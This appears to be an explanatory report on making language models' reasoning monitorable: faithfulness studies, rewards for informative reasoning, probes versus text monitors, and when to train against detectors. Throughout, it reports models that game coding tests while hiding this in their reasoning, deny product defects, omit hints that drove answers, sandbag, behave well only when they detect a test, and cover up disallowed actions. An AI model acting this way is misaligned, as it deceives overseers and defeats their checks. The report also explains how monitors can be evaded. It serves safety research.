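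*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a study that trained a model with obfuscated reasoning to reason more openly. Afterwards, a monitor reading the model's reasoning had higher recall, meaning it caught a larger share of the hacks. But the model might only have stopped hacking on the difficult prompts or switched to more obvious hacks. To control for this, the researchers recalculated recall using only prompts on which both versions of the model had hacked, and separately using only the kind of hack that the original model produced. Recall rose in both comparisons. They also had a language model separate deliberate special-casing of the tests from failed attempts at a general solution that happened to pass, because an honest mistake involves no intent for the monitor to detect. The conclusion also held when they counted only the deliberate hacks.

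## Making stated reasoning more informative without training on the probe

A developer can also train a model to write more informative reasoning without using the probe in training. Unlike steering, this changes the model permanently, and the model gets no reward for evading the probe. The developer can then use the probe to check the result, provided they test whether it is still accurate after training.

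### Rewarding only the right answer

The simplest approach is to reward correct answers on problems hard enough that the model needs its written reasoning. Anthropic tried this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers used a hint test like those described earlier to measure how often the reasoning mentioned a hint that the model had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For a more worrying class of hints, such as a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

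The researchers suspected that the models rarely needed their written reasoning for these questions, so they trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems. Faithfulness rose by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, then levelled off at 28% and 20%. If those gains are measured up to the plateau, the model started at about 17% and 14%, and gained only about 11 and 6 percentage points.

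In another experiment, the researchers rewarded wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to follow the hint in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. The reward depended only on the answer, so the model got no extra reward for mentioning the hint. Training on outputs alone can even make the reasoning look safer than the behaviour. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* proposes two mitigations for this problem.

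To measure how this early rise varies with the training data, Xiong and colleagues trained two small models for 800 steps on different kinds of problems. Their main measure of monitorability was how well a text monitor could detect the influence of hints, scored as its TPR times its true negative rate (1 − FPR). The table gives the average gains on science, coding and general questions.

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
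|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All kinds, including code | +0.15 | +0.09 |

The early column makes the results look somewhat better because it uses the best result from those 300 steps. Xiong and colleagues also found that the gains coincided with less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, but not with answers that depended more on the reasoning. A model may therefore mention hints more often without relying any more on its written reasoning. *RFEval* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can lower the faithfulness of reasoning.

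### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues reward the reasoning directly. Their objective is the mutual information I(O; Z | X) from the previous section, which measures how much the reasoning Z helps a reader predict the output O beyond what the prompt X reveals. Suppose that half of a model's reasoning on a coding problem describes a hack and the other half describes an honest solution:

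| Relation between reasoning and code | Code hacks after "hack" reasoning | Code hacks after "honest" reasoning | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Usually match | 90% | 10% | 0.37 |
| Always match | 100% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Always opposite | 0% | 100% | 0.69 |

The last row shows a weakness of the measure. Reasoning that always describes the opposite of what the code does is false, but it predicts the code perfectly, so it scores as high as honest reasoning.

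To turn this into a reward, the researchers sample a group of n responses to each prompt. They then ask how probable each output oᵢ is after its own reasoning zᵢ, compared with its average probability after all the reasoning in the group:

rᵢ = (1 / length of oᵢ) × ln [p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) / average over k of p(oᵢ | x, zₖ)]

For example, one output in a group of four responses might have a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others. The average is 0.25, so the logarithm is ln(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If the probability were 0.25 after all four, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would contain nothing specific to that output. All these probabilities come from the model being trained, so the method needs no labels, monitor or probe.

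The researchers cap the reward within each group so that the most informative quarter of responses all get the same amount. Training then concentrates on the least informative reasoning. They also limit how much training can change the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning, using the χ² divergence:

χ² = average of (new probability / old probability − 1)², over outputs from the old distribution

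If a piece of reasoning used to lead to two programs equally often and now leads to one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.64. The limits in the main experiments were between 0.4 and 1. These limits make it harder for the model to raise its reward by giving words a new private meaning. The model can still change which reasoning it writes, and therefore how it behaves. It might keep hacking and say so, which is the disclosure described in the first section, or reason its way to an honest solution, which is the changed process.

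### Repairing degraded reasoning

The researchers first tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, including a Qwen2.5-7B model that passed visible coding tests by hacking and hid this in its reasoning, and a customer-support version of GPT-OSS-120B that denied product defects. In the table, a bad response is a hack for the coding model and a denial of a real defect for the support model. The last column shows the bad responses multiplied by the share of them that a text monitor missed.

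| Model | Bad responses | Share of these that the monitor caught | Bad and missed, as a share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85% |
| Coding, after | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17% |
| Support, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34% |
| Support, after | 24.5% | 93.1% | 2% |

Both models behaved better, and the monitor caught more of the bad behaviour that remained. On the coding model, the monitor's false positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. It still missed more than 60% of the hacks, so the method did not make it reliable there. The support model's 93.1% depends on how the researchers ran the test. In a separate analysis in the paper, the monitor's catch rate was 65.8% after training, up from 24.3%.

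The coding model improved mostly because training taught it to write better reasoning. The original model could already turn good reasoning into correct code. In a further experiment, the researchers gave the original model the trained model's reasoning, and the programs it wrote passed all the tests, including hidden ones, 47.6% of the time, almost the same as the trained model's 48.2%. With its own reasoning, the original model managed only 12.0%.

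The original model often described a general algorithm and then wrote a program that hard-coded the answers to the visible tests. A language model judged that reasoning and program agreed in 6.8% of cases before training and 78.6% after. Among the trained models' hacks, the monitor caught 65 of the 88 whose reasoning matched the program and 6 of the 56 whose reasoning did not.

Reasoning could predict an output for two less interesting reasons: the model writes more, or it copies its answer into the reasoning. Neither explains most of the 37.4% catch rate for the trained coding models. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, but when the coding model was trained with a reward for length alone, the monitor caught only 3.9% of hacks at about the same average length. About a third of the trained coding models' responses contained copied answers,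 but removing the copies lowered the catch rate only to 35.6%.

Without the χ² limit, the monitor caught 54.5% of the coding model's hacks, but it also flagged 20.1% of the other responses, and the share of correct programs fell from 48.6% to 20.7%.

The method did less for the third model, a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained to reason briefly. On GPQA-Diamond, training for brevity had cut the median reasoning from 881 tokens to 261 and lowered a judge's monitorability score from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability, and 42% and 24% on two other benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, it also kept 80% of the reduction in length. Rewarding length was competitive with the method for this model, so restoring some of the missing text may account for much of the improvement. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026)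 compares three ways of training for shorter reasoning and suggests that such losses are not inevitable.

### Models without degraded reasoning

The method also helped a model that nobody had deliberately degraded. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on each of three sets of harmful requests. They then tried to predict from part of its reasoning whether it would give an unsafe answer, using either a language model that read the text or a linear probe on the activations. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe answers, so random guessing would score about 50%.

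| Requests | Text monitor, before | Text monitor, after | Probe, before | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% | 71.4% | 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 73.4% | 74.1% | 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 73.6% |

The reasoning became slightly shorter, so length can't explain these gains. The answers also didn't become more dependent on the reasoning. One likely cause is that the model wrote fewer misleading plans. Among partial reasoning that led to a safe answer on HarmBench, the share containing a plan to comply with the request fell from 69% before training to 24% after.

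The probe improved along with the text monitor, which is encouraging for a developer who wants to keep a probe in reserve. Without the χ² limit, however, unsafe answers on HarmBench fell to 3.7% but the probe's balanced accuracy dropped to 60.0%, below its starting value.

On two other tasks, the researchers measured the share of responses with at least one passage that clearly shifted the final answer. This share rose slightly in every comparison, for example from 41.9% to 45.5% on GPQA-Diamond, but the 95% intervals overlapped. The researchers did not establish how well any of the gains persist after further training or when a model adapts to avoid monitoring.

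### Reasoning that predicts the answer but omits the motive

In the first section's example, Qwen switched to answer B because of a hidden tag and wrote a scientific derivation of B. Anyone who reads that derivation can predict the answer. If Qwen's other responses to the prompt derive A and answer A, the mutual information is already at its maximum. Mentioning the tag would not help a reader predict the answer, so the reward does not encourage mentioning it.

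The theory behind the method has the same limit. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* assumes that a monitor is looking for some property Y of the output, such as whether code hacks the tests. The information in the reasoning then splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The information that reasoning carries about the output consists of information about the property and information about everything else in the output. Training can increase the total without increasing the information about the property. Suppose a model writes four programs equally often: a hack and an honest solution in each of two coding styles. Reasoning that reveals only the style carries 0.69 nats of information about the output, but none about whether the program is a hack.

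A motive is harder still, because it is not a property of the output. Qwen can answer B because of the tag or because it would have chosen B anyway. The answer is the same in both cases, so the output alone cannot show which reason applied.

One experiment in *Monitorability Is Trainable* comes close to this case. The model judged whether people had behaved wrongly, and the prompt contained a cue favouring answer B. After training, the model chose B about as often as before, but the share of responses in which the reasoning shifted the answer rose from 24% to 32%. This share doesn't measure whether the reasoning mentioned the cue.

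METR, which evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that most safety analyses might not need reasoning that is faithful in every case. But an operator who wants to know why a model gave an answer does need the stated reasoning to include the motive.

Developers can reward disclosure of a motive if they know what to look for. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to questions and had a second model, the monitor, read the reasoning and predict what the first would have answered without the cue. Training favoured reasoning that made this prediction correct, so the model had to say when a cue had changed its answer and avoid attributing its answer to a cue that hadn't. It could still follow cues as long as it said so. For GPT-OSS-120B, training raised a score combining the monitor's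 true positive and true negative rates by about 35 points. On more general changes to the question, prediction accuracy rose by only 2 points, and the improvement did not carry over to cues that argued against an option instead of for one.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses a frozen language model in a similar way. It penalises responses that give the answer favoured by a cue without citing the cue, and responses that claim to rely on the cue but don't give that answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) avoids the extra model by changing the structure of training so that shortcuts have to pass through the written reasoning.

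A developer can use a probe kept out of all this training to look for motives that the text still omits. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes for motivated reasoning would suit this. Suppose 200 responses end in a hinted option, and the hint decided 100 of them. The reasoning predicts the answer in all 200, whether or not the hint decided it. A probe with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% flags 90 responses, 80 of them correctly. If the reasoning mentions the hint in only 10 of the 90, the other 80 are worth rerunning without the hint. If most of those answers change, the developer has found a motive that the reasoning still omits after training.

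Comparing these numbers before and after training shows what the training did. If the model has learned to disclose the hint, the number of flags stays the same and the number of mentions rises. If it has stopped following the hint, the number of flags falls and fewer answers change in the reruns. If the reasoning has only become better at predicting the answer, neither flags nor mentions change much.

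*Monitorability Is Trainable* does not report a check of this kind. Its probe predicted whether an answer would be unsafe, which is a property of the output. A probe for motives would be limited by needing examples in which someone knows what caused the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin used explicit hints in multiple-choice questions and leave open whether their results extend to subtler influences that nobody planted.

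## Deciding whether to intervene and which monitors to hold back

A developer who has confirmed a gap can try to close it or keep it as evidence. Training on the probe may destroy the evidence without closing the gap, and researchers disagree about when to take that risk.

### The most forbidden technique

In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, popularised the phrase "the most forbidden technique" for training a model on the results of the tools that developers use to inspect it. His rule is to train only on the model's final output, never on how the model produced it or on the results of inspection tools. Developers rely on these tools to detect misbehaviour. Training on the results favours misbehaviour that the tools can't detect, so developers can no longer rely on them when they most need to.

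On this view, a gap between a model's stated reasoning and its activations is more useful as a warning than as a training target. If a coding model describes an ordinary algorithm while a probe indicates that it is gaming the tests, the developer has learned something that may apply well beyond coding, and needs the original model to investigate further. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and a developer who has trained the gap away may no longer be able to find out.

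*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* compares the danger to natural selection. Training for capabilities keeps producing new bad behaviours, and training on an inspection tool removes the ones the tool catches. Suppose each round of capabilities training adds ten bad habits, of which a probe catches eight. If the developer trains those eight away every time, two habits remain after one round and 20 after ten. The probe detects none of the 20, so its readings look clean after every round. If training only hides some of the eight habits from the probe instead of removing them, more than 20 remain.

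The same post would allow the technique under three conditions. The company should do no capabilities training afterward, which prevents the build-up over many rounds. It should run evaluations on the version from before the technique was applied, because the new version deserves no more trust than the old one. It should also make the old version as widely available as the new one, so that outsiders can examine it too.

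### Every training signal is a proxy

A 2026 literature review on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, argues that developers shouldn't rule out using activations in alignment training in advance. Developers seldom know for certain whether a model is aligned, so they have to train on something they can measure, which could be the output, the chain of thought, the activations or some combination. A model can learn to satisfy any of these measures without becoming aligned.

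Training only on outputs doesn't reliably protect the inspection tools either. In some of the experiments described earlier, the written reasoning became less informative even when the reward depended only on the task. Mowshowitz's rule removes only one cause of this damage.

Training on a detector could also have a large benefit. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that detectors that remain reliable under pressure could help produce aligned models as well as diagnose misaligned ones. White-box tools read a model's activations, so they can detect knowledge that the model never states. The argument depends on the detectors' reliability, which a developer has to establish for each one.

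Leaving known dishonesty in place is also harmful, and how harmful depends on what the developer does with the probe's flags. Suppose a model conceals test-gaming in 300 of 10,000 solutions, and a probe catches 80% of these cases. Suppose also that training on the probe reduces the cases to 60 but lowers the catch rate to 20%.

| | Concealed gaming | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the probe | 300 | 240 | 60 |
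| After | 60 | 12 | 48 |

If nobody acts on the flags, training reduces the number of bad solutions users receive from 300 to 60. If engineers block every flagged solution, training reduces it only from 60 to 48, and the developer loses most of its ability to notice the next problem. A probe that already protects users is therefore a poor choice of training signal.

### Kokotajlo's narrower rule

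Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, has proposed a less restrictive rule than Mowshowitz's. He proposes that developers should reserve some way of checking the model that they don't use in training, and should not train on anything remotely similar to it either. This would let them train on a probe, which Mowshowitz's rule forbids because a probe is an inspection tool, as long as they hold back a sufficiently different check.

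The LessWrong review treats this as the real red line and adds some conditions of its own:

- The developer should know how closely the training signal and the held-back check are related, since two measures can have the same blind spots or get worse together during training.
- The gradient should not pass through the probe, because that puts direct pressure on the activations.
- The model should have an easy honest way to earn the reward. In Goodfire's work on hallucinations, for example, the model could state the facts it knew and admit ignorance about the rest.

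The last condition is the hardest to check in advance. The review does not settle whether probe penalties would distort activations more on tasks where honest success is difficult, which are often the tasks where a model has the most reason to cheat.

### Whether probes are safer to train on than text monitors

The review also argues that training on a probe is less dangerous than training on a monitor that reads the chain of thought. A developer can hold back probes built from other data or at other layers, and can build new ones after training. If training against a text monitor moves the concealed reasoning from the text into the activations, every text monitor will miss it. People also read the chain of thought directly but cannot read raw activations, so human auditors lose less if training makes a probe unreliable. The review concedes that a probe penalty also changes the text.

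Comparing only monitors of the same type makes text monitors look worse than they are, because a developer who trains against a text monitor can still hold back a probe, which worked well in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. But a developer who trains against one probe has more left to hold back, since both text monitors and other probes remain.

How much that reserve is worth depends on how often the probes fail on the same cases. Suppose the training probe and the held-out probe each miss a share m of bad cases, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Both then miss a share m² + ρm(1 − m) of all bad cases. Dividing by m and subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of the training probe's misses that the held-out probe catches:

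(1 − m)(1 − ρ)

With m = 20%, each probe catches 80% of bad cases in every row of this table:

| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Bad cases both probes miss, per 1,000 | Training probe's misses that the held-out probe catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 80 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 160 | 20% |
| 1 | 200 | 0% |

The last column matters most, because training pushes the model towards the cases that the training probe misses. A held-out probe with an excellent overall score can be nearly useless on those cases.

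There are good reasons to expect monitors' errors to be highly correlated. Probes trained on labels from the same language model can learn the same labelling mistakes. Two lie detectors at different layers may both depend on the model representing its behaviour as dishonest, so both could miss behaviour that the model has come to represent as justified. Probes can also get worse together when the task changes. In AISI's research on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, *Rogue AI agents* reports that deception probes did well at first while a text monitor got worse as the tasks became harder. In later experiments on larger models and harder tasks, the probes got worse too.

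In the experiments described earlier, new probes could still detect harmfulness after training against fixed ones, but a new probe caught no more of the few lies left after SOLiD training than the old one did. A new probe also needs labelled examples of what the model does after training, and those examples have to come from a test that doesn't use the old probe. The review's claim is therefore most convincing where the developer can test behaviour directly, because otherwise the developer can't easily build the replacement probes that are supposed to make the training safe.

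### What institutions say about monitoring activations

Several institutions now want better white-box monitoring because written reasoning is becoming less reliable. According to Lindsey's post, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from a long-term effort to fully understand neural networks towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. One of its aims is to catch misalignment that a model does not put into words. The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy white-box monitors.

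The interpretability team at Google DeepMind also turned towards practical work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) list effective monitoring with probes, which takes little compute, among the things their field is well placed to provide. But they say most existing interpretability techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought, which is where developers would most like to use them. They also warn that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark but fail on strategic deception.

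AISI puts more emphasis on uncertainty about the tools, and its *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

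Taylor wrote in a personal post that testers can usually find hidden goals that researchers have planted in a model, for example with white-box techniques, if the model is aware of those goals. He added that this may be unusually easy under today's conditions. Planting the goal also makes the test easier, because someone knows what the goal is and can tell when the search has succeeded.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layered monitoring of the company's internal traffic, starting with activation probes, then a language model as reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. In a statement quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI says that further declines in monitorability like the one in GPT-6 Astra would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misaligned behaviour with its current systems.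 The company is looking into activation monitoring as an alternative, and into training that encourages monitorability without giving models a reason to obfuscate.

An institution can want better probes whether or not it supports training against them. But if text monitors keep getting weaker, developers will depend more on white-box monitors to check their models, so making a probe unreliable by training against it will do more harm.

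### A decision procedure

1. Confirm the gap with a test that doesn't use the probe. If no such test exists, use the probe only for audits.
2. Save the model, the transcripts and the activations, then look for the cause.
3. Start with the correction that changes the least.
4. Before training, hold back monitors that differ from the probe in data, layer and method.
5. Write down in advance which results will stop the training.
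6. Test the corrected model again, and include a check that nobody has used to guide the work.

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a coding model can see and edit the tests for each task. A probe flags 500 of its 10,000 solutions for gaming the tests, although the written reasoning for those 500 describes an ordinary algorithm.

#### Confirming the gap

Engineers randomly sample 200 of the 500 flagged solutions. They look for edited tests and for code that recognises the visible test cases, and they run hidden tests. Failing a hidden test is not enough to count as gaming, because honest code can also be wrong. They find 150 cases of gaming and 50 honest solutions, which suggests that about 375 of the 500 flags are right.

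To estimate how many cases the probe misses, they also check 500 of the other 9,500 solutions and find 5 with undisclosed gaming. That suggests the probe missed about 95 cases out of a total of 470, for a TPR of 80%. With only 5 cases in the sample, the true number of missed cases could be from about 30 to 220, which puts the TPR between 63% and 92%.

#### Finding the cause

The engineers give the model the 150 gamed tasks again, this time without access to the tests. It solves 90 of them honestly, so it didn't need the shortcut there. It fails the other 60, where it had gamed the tests instead of reporting that it couldn't solve the problem. Preventing the shortcut on those tasks will leave it with no solution to offer.

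The habit may also come from the training data. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, OLMo 2 7B learned during DPO training to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire used a probe to find the training examples responsible, then removed them and retrained the model, which significantly reduced the behaviour. For the coding model, a similar search might turn up example solutions that detected the visible tests and still received full marks.

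#### Trying the least invasive correction

Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to begin with simple methods and add complexity only once those have failed. Applied to corrections, that gives an order based on how much each option depends on the probe:

| Correction | How it uses the probe |
|---|---|
| Make the tests read-only and invite the model to report failure | not at all |
| Send flagged solutions to an engineer or back for another attempt | to select outputs |
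| Remove flagged examples from the training data and retrain | to select data |
| Drop flagged attempts during reinforcement learning | to select which attempts count |
| Subtract a penalty from the reward for flagged attempts | as part of the reward |

Training the model to write more informative reasoning, without using the probe, would go before the last two rows. Passing a gradient through the probe is not on the list, for the reason given above.

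Suppose read-only tests and a new prompt cut undisclosed gaming from about 470 solutions in 10,000 to about 160. Most of the remaining gamed solutions contain code that recognises the visible test cases. The developer could stop here and have engineers review the flags. If 160 is too many to review, the next step is to filter the training data, and the one after that is to drop flagged attempts during reinforcement learning. Dropping attempts comes before penalising them because dropping avoided the drift in probe scores in Wong and colleagues' runs.

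#### Choosing the monitors to hold back

Call the probe that will select the attempts A. The developer collects 400 confirmed cases of gaming, of which A misses 80, and tries two candidates for the reserve:

| Candidate | Caught, of all 400 | Caught, of the 80 that A missed |
|---|---|---|
| B, trained on A's labels at another layer | 320 | 16 |
| C, an attention probe at another layer, trained on the engineers' labels | 280 | 52 |

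C is the better monitor to hold back, even though B has the better overall score. C catches 65% of the cases that A missed, while B catches only 20%. By the formula above, the correlation between A's misses and B's is 0.75.

If 1% of unflagged solutions contain undisclosed gaming, engineers would have to read about 8,000 of them to find 80 cases that A misses. Hidden tests can shorten the search by picking out solutions that pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones, although this sample will leave out gamed code that passes both.

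The comparison also covers only blind spots that exist before training. To see whether training makes A and C worse together, the developer can train a small copy of the model against A and then measure C's catch rate on newly confirmed cases.

A reserve can include methods that need no examples of gaming, such as a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that auditing agents with one did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without that model's training data. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. It averages Jacobians over many token positions. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later vector would change if a number in an earlier one changed slightly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar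 activations and largely discarding the groups that gave poor readings. In their preliminary tests, the new version more reliably showed the intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning.

These methods all read the same activations, so a change in how the model represents gaming could affect all of them. The developer should therefore also hold back a set of hidden tests, preferably written by engineers who have not seen the training tasks.

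#### Setting the stopping rules

Before the developer starts dropping flagged attempts, the team writes down what will end the run. For this model, it might stop if any of the following happens:

- After 200 steps, hidden tests and engineers' checks show that gaming has fallen by less than a third.
- A's flags fall much faster than confirmed gaming does.
- C catches less than 60% of newly confirmed cases.
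- The share of problems that the model solves honestly drops by more than 2 percentage points.

The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but choosing them before the run prevents the team from explaining away a bad result because the run was expensive. The checks should also continue after an early decline in hacking, since it can return.

If a rule stops the run, the team should return to the saved model and keep C out of the training signal. C can detect what A can't, but training on it would leave no monitor in reserve.

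Frequent checks can also make a held-back monitor less independent. If the team saves 20 versions of the model and releases the one that scores best on C, it has used C to select the model. Suppose each version independently has a 2% chance that C wrongly rates it clean. The chance that C wrongly rates at least one of the 20 clean is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and the team is likely to pick that version. The team can use C for the stopping rules, but the final check has to use something that played no part in choosing the version, such as the held-back hidden tests.

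#### Testing again

After training, the team repeats the behavioural test, runs A on the new model and trains a fresh probe, as in the comparison described earlier. Suppose A now flags 60 solutions in 10,000. Engineers read all 60 and find 45 cases of gaming, then check 500 unflagged solutions and find none. Up to about 0.6% of the unflagged solutions could still contain gaming, or about 60 more cases. That would bring the total to about 105, down from 160, so the improvement is probably real. Checking a larger sample would give a more precise estimate of its size.

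A clean result on a behavioural test can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. Nanda and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model to suppress its awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The coding team should run its final check on tasks that look like ordinary work, and repeat part of it with similar steering. Steering can also change behaviour through side effects, so a higher rate under steering is a reason to investigate further but does not by itself prove that the model was hiding something.

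The team should keep the saved model even if the correction succeeds. If gaming later appears in a form that none of the monitors catch, engineers can compare the two versions to see whether it began before or during the training.
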